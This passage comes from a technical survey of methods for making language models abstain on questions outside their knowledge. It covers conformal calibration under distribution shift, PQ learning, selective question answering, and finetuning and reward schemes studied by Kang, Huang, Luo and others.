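| 100% | 5% |
| 95% | 9.75% |
| 90% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 5% | 95.25% |

If the calibrated subjects make up only 5% of the questions, the bound is 95.25%, which is hardly better than no bound. To lower it to 10%, the developer needs $p \geq 0.90/0.95$, or about 95%. A stricter threshold barely helps, because the term $1 - p$ remains even if the model makes no errors on the calibrated subjects. With $\alpha = 0$, a bound of 10% still requires $p$ to be at least 90%.

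No proof can tighten this bound without an extra assumption. A model could just meet the limit on the calibrated subjects and be confidently wrong about everything else. Its overall error would equal the bound, but its calibration results would look exactly like those of a model that is careful everywhere. Real models are rarely that bad, but the developer needs evidence from outside the calibration set to know this.

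The most direct remedy is to raise $p$ to 1 by calibrating on a sample of real users' questions. This requires reliable answers on every subject that users ask about, updated whenever the mix of questions changes. Sometimes this isn't possible. A new product has no users to sample from, and *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that privacy rules may prohibit labelling real users' data.

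### A worked mixture

The worst case is too pessimistic for most models. In a milder example with invented numbers, the developer takes both the finetuning data and the calibration set from the same few subjects, which account for 5% of users' questions. The model abstains more readily on these subjects than on others.

| Subjects | Questions | Answer rate | Answers | Error among answers | Wrong answers |
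|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touched | 500 | 80% | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| Untouched | 9,500 | 90% | 8,550 | 25% | 2,138 |
| All | 10,000 | 89.5% | 8,950 | 24% | 2,146 |

On the touched subjects, the model answers 1.6% of all questions wrongly, well below a 5% limit. Across all subjects, it answers 21% of questions wrongly, and 24% of the answers it gives are wrong.

Even eliminating every error on the touched subjects would lower the overall error among answers only from 23.97% to 23.88%. To bring it down to 5%, the error on the untouched subjects would have to fall to about 5.1%.

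### Reweighting the calibration questions

Sometimes the calibration set contains all the right subjects in the wrong proportions. If medicine makes up a tenth of the calibration questions and half of users' questions, the developer can count each medical calibration question nine times, which gives medicine half of the total. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved that conformal prediction stays valid under this kind of correction. Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of correct answers to each input stays the same. Each calibration question $x$ gets the weight

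$$w(x) = \frac{\text{probability of } x \text{ among users' questions}}{\text{probability of } x \text{ in the calibration set}}$$

The same formula gives the new question a weight. The abstention rule from the previous section then uses weights instead of counts. The total weight of the wrong answers, plus the weight of the new question, must not exceed $\alpha$ times the total weight of all questions, including the new one.

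Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method for prediction sets on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage over 5,000 random splits. Without a shift, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage. When they resampled the test data to favor certain measurements, coverage dropped to 82.2%, and the correct weights brought it back to 90.8%.

The results with weights varied more from split to split, because reweighting shrinks the effective sample. A common rule of thumb puts the effective size at

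$$\hat{n} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate reweighting with two groups, and a similar example shows how much it can reduce the effective sample size. Suppose a calibration set has 950 history questions and 50 chemistry questions, while users ask 5% history and 95% chemistry. Each history question then has a weight of about 0.05 and each chemistry question a weight of 19. The effective size of the 1,000-question set is 55, little more than the number of chemistry questions alone.

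With only two chemistry questions in the calibration set, each would have a weight of 475. A new chemistry question would then carry about a third of the total weight. That alone exceeds 5%, so the system would have to decline every chemistry question. With no chemistry questions, the formula divides by zero and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem requires overlap, meaning that any kind of question users ask must have some chance of appearing in the calibration set. Reweighting can therefore correct for subjects that are rare in the calibration data, but not for missing ones. Recent work such as *KMM-CP* (2026) still assumes overlap.

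The developer must also know the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues note that one can estimate them from a large set of unlabelled test inputs, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is. Weighting questions also can't help if the same questions now get different scores. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found this when language models read other agents' unanimous wrong answers before replying. The questions had not changed, so every weight was 1, but conformal coverage fell from 90% to 74%.

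### Bounds that grow with the size of the shift

Another approach accepts some loss of coverage and limits its size. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the questions are independent and the calibration questions all come from one distribution, at distance $d$ from that of the new question, ordinary conformal prediction loses at most

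$$2d - d^2$$

of its coverage. When a share $1 - p$ of users' questions comes from entirely new subjects and the rest match the calibration set, $d$ equals $1 - p$. With 2% new questions, a target of 95% falls to no less than 91.0%. (The mixture argument gives 93.1%, because it uses the fact that the other 98% still match.) With 95% new questions, the permitted loss is 99.75 percentage points, and the bound has no content.

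A sharper version of the theorem compares only the distributions of the scores, so an abstention guarantee could hold on subjects that never appeared in the calibration set. For example, chemistry and history questions share few words, but a threshold that works for history will also work for chemistry if the model's confidence is related to its correctness in the same way for both. However, checking this condition requires labelled chemistry questions, and a developer who had those could calibrate on them.

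Barber and colleagues also let the user give some calibration points more weight than others, as long as the weights are fixed in advance. This suits gradual drift, where recent data resemble the next case more closely than old data do. On records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the 90% target over a long stretch, while the coverage of the weighted version stayed close to it. A question-answering service could use this method by giving each labelled question 99% of the weight of the one after it. The total weight of all past questions would then never exceed 99, however many the developer had collected, so the service would need a steady supply of new labelled questions.

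### Why no method can protect every question

Even with perfect exchangeability, a model with an average error rate of 5% can be wrong on every question in one subject. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for patients under 25. A guarantee that held separately for each question would rule this out, and it would still hold if the mix of subjects changed.

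No useful guarantee of this kind is possible without assumptions about the data. If a question is not in the calibration set, the calibration data are the same whether the model's answer to it is right or wrong, so the system must answer with the same probability in both cases. When the answer is wrong, every reply is an error. A system that must keep the chance of error on each question at or below 5% can therefore answer this question at most 5% of the time. The same holds for every other question that is unlikely to be in the calibration set. A system that ignored the questions and answered one in twenty at random would do just as well on these questions. If the 5% limit instead applies to the error rate among the answers the system gives, it can never answer such a question.

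For numerical predictions, the corresponding result is that prediction intervals must have infinite average length at almost every input, except inputs that occur repeatedly. This exception matters in practice because a question that thousands of users ask can appear in the calibration set, and the developer can check the answer.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement: the guarantee should hold for every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. Running the ordinary method with error level $\alpha\delta$ instead of $\alpha$ meets this requirement. For 5% error in every group of at least 10%, this means 0.5% error overall. They proved that no method can meet the requirement with substantially shorter intervals. The requirement is so strict because it covers every group of that size, including one made up of the questions that the model gets wrong. If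 all of a system's errors fall into one group with a share of $\delta$, keeping that group's error below $\alpha$ means keeping the total below $\alpha\delta$.

For abstention, protecting every group that makes up a thousandth of users' questions would require an overall limit of 0.005%. The conformal rule would then need at least 19,999 calibration questions with no wrong answers before the system could answer anything. A more recent paper, *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), still describes these as fundamental limits.

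### Guarantees for subjects chosen in advance

The impossibility results concern arbitrary groups, but guarantees are possible if the developer lists the groups beforehand. In *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) let the user choose a set of functions of the input, such as one indicator for each subject. Their method fits a threshold that varies with the input, and it keeps the promised coverage when the data is reweighted by any function in the set. With one indicator per subject, coverage holds within every subject, and so for any mix of them.

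The user therefore doesn't need to know which shift will occur, only a list of shifts that might. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that this list is usually unknown too, and that the prediction sets can become too large to be useful. Gibbs and colleagues can also use a set of functions rich enough to describe any shift of this kind, but then the method no longer guarantees the target coverage and instead estimates the coverage it achieves. Either way, the functions only reweight the calibration distribution, and no reweighting can raise the probability of a subject with no calibration questions above zero.

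Useful coverage guarantees for small groups require a lot of data. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025), which allows groups to overlap, bounds how far a group's coverage can deviate from the target, and this bound is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. With 10,000 calibration questions, a 95% target and 95% confidence, one term of the bound alone allows a deviation of 28 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of the data. For groups below about 3%, that term exceeds 100 points.

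Calibrating each subject separately gives much better numbers. If the model answers $n$ questions on a subject without a mistake, the developer can use the binomial equation from the previous section to certify an error below 5% with 95% confidence once

$$0.95^n \leq 0.05$$

This takes 59 questions. If the model makes one mistake, it takes 93.

However, with 1,000 subjects at 95% confidence each, up to 50 of the certificates could be wrong on average. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the developer can divide the failure probability by 1,000, and the condition becomes $0.95^n \leq 0.00005$. That takes 194 answered questions per subject, all correct, or 194,000 in total, about 12 times as many as the 16,000 facts in the finetuning set imagined earlier. If the model answers 80% of the questions, the developer has to ask roughly 243,000 to get that many answers.

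The harder part is getting 194 right answers in a row. A model with a true error of 2% meets the 5% limit, but it would answer 194 questions without a mistake only about 2% of the time, so it would earn certificates for about 20 of the 1,000 subjects. A longer test that allows some mistakes would help. With 700 answers per subject and up to 14 mistakes, the same model would have slightly better than even odds of passing, but the developer would need 700,000 answered questions. The total is so large because every subject needs its own sample; the number of subjects inside the logarithm hardly affects it.

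### Declining whatever the training data cannot settle

The methods so far try to justify answers on new subjects. Goldwasser and colleagues instead make the system decline when its training data leave the answer open. They call their goal PQ learning, after a training distribution $P$ and a test distribution $Q$ that can differ from it in any way, with no overlap required. The learner gets labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$. It then has to produce a classifier and a set of inputs to answer, such that with high probability

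$$\text{share of } P \text{ declined} + \text{share of } Q \text{ answered wrongly} \leq \epsilon$$

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Look for a second classifier of the same type that agrees with the first on the training examples but often disagrees with it on the test inputs that the system still accepts.
3. Decline all inputs on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such second classifier exists.

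If two classifiers fit the training data equally well and disagree about a test input, those data can't show which one is right. The unlabelled test inputs are essential because if a classifier makes even one error, a test set can repeat it thousands of times, and a system that never looks at the test inputs can't detect the repetition. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on lower-case handwritten letters and tested on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. A version of the algorithm that uses no labels abstained on most of the capitals and was highly accurate on the remaining inputs.

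This guarantee holds under arbitrary shift, but the definition doesn't limit how much of $Q$ the system declines. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this share is at most the share of $P$ it declines plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. In the example with 95% new subjects, the distance is 0.95, so the system could decline all the new questions and still satisfy the definition.

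The theorem also assumes that some classifier of the chosen type labels every input from both distributions correctly. If the best one is wrong on a fraction $\eta$ of inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. Ignoring constants, if the best classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate below about 10%.

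The approach would abstain on far too many questions if applied directly to facts. A rule can match every birthday in the training data and still assign any date to a new person, so the data can't determine a new birthday, even if the language model learned it in pretraining. A more promising target is the yes-or-no question of whether the model's answer is right. The theorem would then require a simple rule that predicts the model's mistakes equally well on subjects inside and outside the training data. Experiments would have to test whether such a rule exists.

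### How confidence scores behave under shift

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) is an early test of what happens to a model's confidence scores when the questions change. Kamath, Jia and Liang trained the language model BERT on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They then tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets, whose passages included news articles and web snippets. The model always had a passage to read, so the test did not measure stored knowledge.

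When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets. A developer who used SQuAD to find the score at which 80% of answers are right would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy on the other datasets.

Kamath and colleagues tried to fix this with a calibrator, a second model that predicts whether the first one is right. Its inputs were the lengths of the passage and the answer and the five highest probabilities. They trained one version on SQuAD questions only, and another on a mix of SQuAD and a dataset not used in the test. The table shows how many questions each method could answer at a given accuracy, averaged over all 20 combinations of datasets.

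| Confidence score | Answer rate at 80% accuracy | Answer rate at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and one other dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of right and wrong answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The model was right on about 60% of the mixed questions, so even with a perfect confidence score it could answer only 75% of them at 80% accuracy. The best calibrator in the table closed about 30% of the gap between using the model's own probability and this ceiling. Examples from a third dataset therefore help with an unseen dataset, but mainly when the two are similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets, helped each other most, and no dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Also training the question-answering model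 on unanswerable questions made almost no difference to the calibrator's results.

These answer rates also overstate how well all the methods would do in practice, because the threshold was set using the test questions to reach the desired accuracy. A developer facing unknown subjects can't do that. The table shows how well the scores rank answers, but choosing the threshold is a separate problem.

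*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 abstention methods for classifiers on 44 datasets of images and tables. For 20 image datasets, it also tested a much more extreme shift by replacing the test images with random pixels, which a good system should always decline. None of the 16 methods in this test did so on every dataset. The best one, which measures the disagreement among several networks, still classified 22% of the noise images on average. On one dataset of tissue images, most methods classified nearly all of the noise images that replaced them. The method that was best at declining noise was not among the best on ordinary test images, so a developer who picks a method by its performance on familiar data may get one that does worse on unfamiliar data. The benchmark contains no text, and random pixels are much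 stranger than a question about an untouched subject, though they should also be much easier to detect.

A detector for unfamiliar inputs would not be enough, either. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) distinguishes errors on familiar inputs, errors on inputs whose true class is not on the classifier's list, and errors on inputs that look different but belong to a known class. For a language model, the rough equivalents are mistakes on subjects covered in finetuning, answers about entities that don't exist, and mistakes on subjects finetuning didn't cover. Even a perfect detector would miss every mistake on the covered subjects and reject every correct answer on the others. In the experiments of Kamath and colleagues, the SQuAD model correctly answered about 39% of the questions from the other datasets, and a system that declined all those questions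 would have lost these answers.

Liang and colleagues proposed a score based on the margin between the classifier's two highest raw outputs. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) built on this with a result from statistics that the best possible score is the ratio of how likely an input is among those the classifier gets right to how likely it is among those it gets wrong. They estimated this ratio from the input's distance to labelled examples of each kind, and then added the margin score. They compared scores on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is no better than declining at random. Their test sets combined ordinary and shifted inputs.

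| Score | Images (average over seven datasets) | Amazon reviews with new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 0.387 | 0.401 |
| Margin between the top two outputs | 0.200 | 0.410 |
| Best combination with the distance score | 0.163 | 0.387 |

The improvement on images is large, but most of it comes from the margin alone. On text, the margin did slightly worse than the plain probability, and the best combination did barely better. The text model was a small classifier that rated reviews, so these results are weak evidence about large language models answering factual questions. They suggest that a score can help a lot under one kind of shift and hardly at all under another. Even a better ranking has no guarantee on new subjects, because the threshold depends on labelled data from other subjects.

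A developer may at least be able to notice that the questions have changed. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, do this using the answer rate. They compute bounds on it at several confidence thresholds from a sample of ordinary inputs, then raise an alarm if the rates in a window of recent inputs violate the bounds. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and in tests with shifted images it was mostly more sensitive than earlier detectors. In the worked mixture above, the answer rate rises from the expected 80% to 89.5%. In a window of 200 questions, that would mean about 179 answers instead of the expected 160, a difference of more than three standard deviations. A check for changes in either direction would probably catch it.

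The alarm gives no new threshold, though, and it works only if the confidence scores change. If the model were just as confident on the untouched subjects as on the touched ones, it would answer 80% of the questions about each, so the answer rate would not change. About 24% of the answers would still be wrong.

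## How finetuning sets the response to unfamiliar questions

A confidence threshold makes a model abstain without changing its weights. The other way is to finetune the model. In a 2023 talk at UC Berkeley, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who then led a team working on ChatGPT, gave an influential account of why this is difficult. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and finetuning as learning a function that reads answers off this graph. Suppose the finetuning data contain the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph already contains this fact, the model learns to output what it knows. But if the data also include a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model never learned that it is "Solo", training on that answer teaches the model to guess, even though the label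 is correct.

The person who writes the label can check whether the answer is right but can't see whether the model knows it. Finetuning on a stronger model's responses has the same problem. Goldberg (2023) spells out Schulman's argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and points out that a model finetuned on ChatGPT's responses may learn to make up facts, because some of those responses state facts that only ChatGPT knows. The model may also learn to abstain on questions that it could have answered but ChatGPT could not.

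Goldberg allows that the model might just memorize the new answer, which would do no harm. The harm would come from generalizing from such examples, which is the purpose of finetuning. Commenters on the post raised two objections. First, if training updates all the weights, learning "Solo" might just add a fact to the graph, as pretraining does. Second, in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models finetuned on human demonstrations hallucinated less than purely pretrained ones. That measurement covered tasks where the prompt supplies the facts, which weakens the second objection. But the argument still rested on intuition, without experimental support.

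### One fallback for every unfamiliar question

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the intuition into a prediction. Pretraining has already linked a familiar question to its answer, so finetuning only needs to use the link. An unfamiliar question has no such link, which makes its answer hard to learn. The model can still reduce its average loss by learning what responses to unfamiliar questions look like in general. The best it can do this way is a single distribution over responses, used for all of them:

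$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar finetuning examples, $x_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is its supervision (a target response or a reward function) and $L$ is the training loss. $P$ does not depend on $x_i$, so the response is a blind guess. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that models learn this guess during finetuning and later default to it whenever a question is unfamiliar.

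In supervised finetuning, the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target response. The total loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches how often each response occurs. If half of the unfamiliar examples have the answer B and half have C, giving each letter 50% produces a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per example, while spreading the probability evenly over A to D produces $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If every unfamiliar example has the target "I don't know", always abstaining on them brings the loss to zero. If the targets are all different correct names that the model doesn't know, it minimizes the loss by spreading probability over plausible names, and sampling from that distribution produces hallucinations.

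### Moving the "I don't know" labels

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, a model that had only been pretrained. They finetuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed, so their results don't answer the objection about updating all the weights.

The first test used MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model, after seeing a few solved examples, gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. The answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters in one finetuning set and split equally between B and C in another. Both finetuned models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the distribution of answers to the unfamiliar questions in its finetuning set.

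The second test used trivia questions from TriviaQA. The base model answered each question 12 times, and Kang and colleagues classed a question as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. They then compared three ways to label the finetuning data.

| Labels in the finetuning data | Familiar test questions | Unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers everywhere | Mostly correct answers | Mostly wrong answers |
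| Correct answers, but "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions | Mostly correct answers | Mostly "I don't know" |
| As many "I don't know" labels, placed at random | A mixture of answers and "I don't know" | "I don't know" about as often as on familiar questions |

The random placement is the most informative of the three. That model saw as many "I don't know" labels as the one that abstained sensibly, but how often it abstained no longer depended on how familiar the question was. If 40% of the examples have the label at random, nothing about a question predicts whether it has one, so the model minimizes its expected loss by abstaining 40% of the time on every question, including those it could answer. The abstention examples therefore have to be questions that the particular model can't answer. Labeling obscure-looking questions "I don't know" would probably give a result between the sensible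 model and the random one, since obscurity is only a rough guide to what a model doesn't know.

Kang and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA experiments on Mistral 7B and saw the same pattern. However, their cutoff is fairly strict. A question that the base model answers correctly five times out of 12 is labeled "I don't know", even though SliCK would class the fact as known, so the labels themselves include some over-abstention.

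### Rewards that make abstention worthwhile

Schulman's remedy was to use examples of uncertain replies to teach a model how to abstain, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to abstain. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and receives a score for each. The scorer only has to judge whether a response is right, so nobody needs to find out beforehand what the model knows.

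Kang and colleagues tried two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining earned −3 in one scheme and 0 in the other. On MMLU, a blind guess among the four options earns on average

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times (-3) = -1.75$$

The expected score from guessing is between −3 and 0, so the models should fall back on guessing if abstaining loses 3 points and on abstaining if it loses none. They behaved this way as the questions became less familiar.

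If a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one earns −3, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$. If abstaining also earns −3, answering has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above zero. If abstaining earns 0, answering has the higher expected reward only when $p$ is above 60%, which is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of $c = 0.4$. A developer who wanted a threshold of 90% could keep the other rewards and give 1.5 points for abstaining, because $5 \times 0.9 - 3 = 1.5$.

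The incentive to guess depends on the question format. A blind guess on an open trivia question might have a 1% chance of being right, for an expected reward of −2.95. If abstaining earns −3, guessing is better by only 0.05 points, compared with 1.25 on a four-option question.

Goldberg notes that reinforcement learning can't reward a model for writing "I don't know" if the model never writes it. Kang and colleagues therefore began with supervised finetuning that taught the model to abstain 40% of the time on TriviaQA and 50% of the time on MMLU. Reinforcement learning with no penalty for abstaining then concentrated those abstentions on the unfamiliar questions.

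The benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize reward guessing in the same way. Of the ten they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores responses from 1 to 10, but its rubric may rate an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions. A correct answer would earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a mistake $-t/(1-t)$, so answering would have a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds $t$. A target of 75% gives a penalty of 3. A target of 60% gives a penalty of 1.5, and the resulting scores are half those in Kang and colleagues' scheme.

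A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested stated scoring rules on four leading models from late 2025. The models answered the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. The table shows the average score when 1 point is deducted for each mistake.

| Model | Scoring rule not stated | Scoring rule stated |
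|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and the models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but they still didn't abstain enough. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by replying "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

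The experiment also shows how selecting by accuracy can discourage abstention. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers differed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the method. With a stated penalty of 1, the same method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

### When the scorer is also a model

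Checking every claim in a long response against sources is slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model to predict the score instead. The reward model has gaps in its knowledge too, and Kang and colleagues found that it likewise gives unfamiliar statements a default score. If all the unfamiliar examples in its training data were true, it gave high scores to unfamiliar statements at test time, whether or not they were true. If those examples were all false, it gave low scores.

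An overly generous scorer does more damage than an overly strict one, because it rewards invention. To avoid this, Kang and colleagues trained a reward model on responses written by Llama 2 7B itself. In such data, claims that go beyond Llama 2's knowledge are mostly false, so the reward model learned to score them low. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on responses from GPT-3.5, which include true facts outside Llama 2's knowledge. They then used each reward model to finetune Llama 2 to write biographies and plot summaries, with +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. Their 2024 preprint reports the average share of facts that were true.

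| Finetuning method | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's responses | 53% | 54% |
| Reward model trained on Llama 2's own responses | 64% | 80% |

The supervised model invented a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy when asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early American TV puppet show. The model trained with the cautious scorer described a series of short films featuring puppets, getting only the format wrong. This is partial abstention, in which the model leaves out details it can't support.

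### Only one kind of distance

Kang and colleagues took their test questions from the same distribution as the finetuning data so that they could separate the effect of missing knowledge from the effect of an unusual kind of question. Their test therefore covers only the shortest of the four distances from the finetuning data, new facts of the same kind, and does not show what happens on subjects the finetuning data leaves out.

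The formula predicts one fallback for all unfamiliar questions, so abstention learned on trivia should carry over to contract law if the model has learned to respond to unfamiliarity itself. But a narrower cue might fit the finetuning data almost as well. For example, if most of the unfamiliar trivia questions are about minor athletes, a model that abstains on minor athletes would do nearly as well on held-out trivia as one that abstains when it lacks the answer. The first model would still guess on unfamiliar contract law questions.

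Labeling a few subjects carefully won't make a model abstain on unfamiliar questions in every subject, whether it learns one shared fallback or a separate fallback for each subject. Suppose a finetuning set has 1,000 unfamiliar trivia questions labeled "I don't know" and 9,000 unfamiliar questions on other subjects with correct answers, because nobody checked what the model knew. Only 10% of the unfamiliar examples show abstention, so by the formula, a model with a shared fallback will guess on 90% of unfamiliar questions, even in trivia. A model with separate fallbacks will abstain on unfamiliar trivia questions but guess on the other subjects.

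The hypothesis also applies only to wholly unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that many real questions are partly familiar and that it doesn't predict how a model responds to those.

### Training a rejection option

Labelling unfamiliar examples requires testing the model on every question before finetuning. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, avoid this with a method called Seal, which measures the gap during training. They add a rejection token to the vocabulary. At each position $t$ in the correct answer, Seal compares the probability that the model gives to the correct token $y_t$ with the probability of the model's favorite token, and computes

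$$\alpha_t = \tau \left(1 - \frac{p(y_t)}{\max_w p(w)}\right)$$

The training target then puts $1 - \alpha_t$ on the correct token and $\alpha_t$ on the rejection token. The constant $\tau$, usually 0.5, caps the rejection token's share. Suppose the question is who first walked on the moon, and the model gives "Neil" 10% and "Yuri" 40%. Then $\alpha_t = 0.5 \times (1 - 0.10/0.40) = 0.375$, so the target is 62.5% "Neil" and 37.5% rejection. If "Neil" already has the highest probability, $\alpha_t$ is zero, and an extra term in the loss penalizes any probability on the rejection token.

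The fallback formula suggests why this can work even though the correct answer always keeps at least half of the target probability. Correct answers vary across unfamiliar questions, so a blind guess can give each only a little probability. The rejection token is the same every time, so it can end up more likely than any single name.

Huang and colleagues finetuned three pretrained models on 10,000 question-answer pairs generated from Wikipedia and tested them on other datasets. In the main tests the models never output the rejection token, so the results measure the accuracy of answers rather than abstention. The decoding procedure uses the token's probability only to steer away from uncertain continuations. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about entities, was 33.2% before finetuning, 32.3% after ordinary finetuning and 39.0% with Seal. On TriviaQA, the figures were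 67.0%, 64.1% and 66.5%.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the rejection token tracks what the model knows, using 500 PopQA questions, half of them known to Llama-3-8B. The token had a probability below 10% on 75.2% of the known questions and was among the three most likely tokens on 77.8% of the unknown ones. It clearly carries information about what the model knows, but the two percentages use different criteria and can't be combined into an error rate. When allowed to output the token, the model discards its unfinished sentence and writes a reply such as "I am not sure". In this mode Seal beat R-Tuning, a method that trains on examples sorted into known and unknown, both at answering known questions and at declining unknown ones. Raising $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.8 made Seal decline more of the unknown questions but somewhat worsened its performance on the known ones.

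PopQA is a harder test than held-out trivia because it is a different dataset from the training data. But Huang and colleagues did not exclude the kinds of fact in PopQA from their Wikipedia questions, so finetuning may well have covered its subjects.

### Which examples teach a model to abstain

Most finetuning sets are not designed around abstention, yet they still affect it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, traced this effect to individual examples in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how a measured quantity would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. For an example $z$, the estimate is

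$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

where $L(z)$ is the training loss on the example, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and $f$ is the average log-probability of abstaining responses to 300 test questions. A positive value predicts that more weight on the example will strengthen abstention. One high-scoring example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declined because Alice is fictional. A low-scoring one asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response compared them confidently.

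Luo and colleagues retrained the models after changing the 2.5% of examples at each end of the ranking. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but replacing the responses with abstentions consistently made the models abstain more on unanswerable questions, and replacing the responses with definite answers made the models abstain less. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a much smaller effect.

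The fallback formula predicts a similar contrast between deleting examples and rewriting them. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 unfamiliar questions, all answered. Deleting 2,500 of them leaves 7,500 that are all answered, so the fallback is still to guess. Rewriting the same 2,500 as abstentions raises the share of "I don't know" among unfamiliar examples from zero to 25%. The formula doesn't explain why the choice of examples mattered so much, or why the effect changed during training. Rewriting the most helpful examples often caused a large early increase in abstention that then faded, while the increase from rewriting the most harmful ones tended to come more slowly and last longer.

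The main test used questions with no agreed answer, such as how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world. A model can learn to recognize many of these from their wording, but a question about someone's birthplace looks the same whether or not the model knows the answer. The results may therefore not carry over to facts the model doesn't know.

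## Tests of abstention on subjects left out of finetuning

Kang and colleagues found that finetuning can teach a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions that resemble the finetuning data. Other groups have tested models on domains, datasets and question formats that the finetuning data left out. Some report that abstention carries over well, and others that it hardly carries over. The methods differ, but much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of test questions and what each group counted.

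### R-Tuning

The best-known method is R-Tuning, short for Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning, where "refusal" means abstention. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, applied it to three pretrained models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The procedure is:

1. Ask the base model each training question once. The question counts as certain if the answer matches the reference, and as uncertain if it doesn't.
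2. After the question and its correct answer, add a follow-up that asks whether the model answered accurately from its internal knowledge. Complete it with "I am sure" for a certain question and "I am unsure" for an uncertain one.
3. Finetune the model on these texts in the ordinary way, counting the loss only on the answer and the statement of certainty.
4. At test time, let the model answer, then add the follow-up and the words "I am", and see how the model continues.

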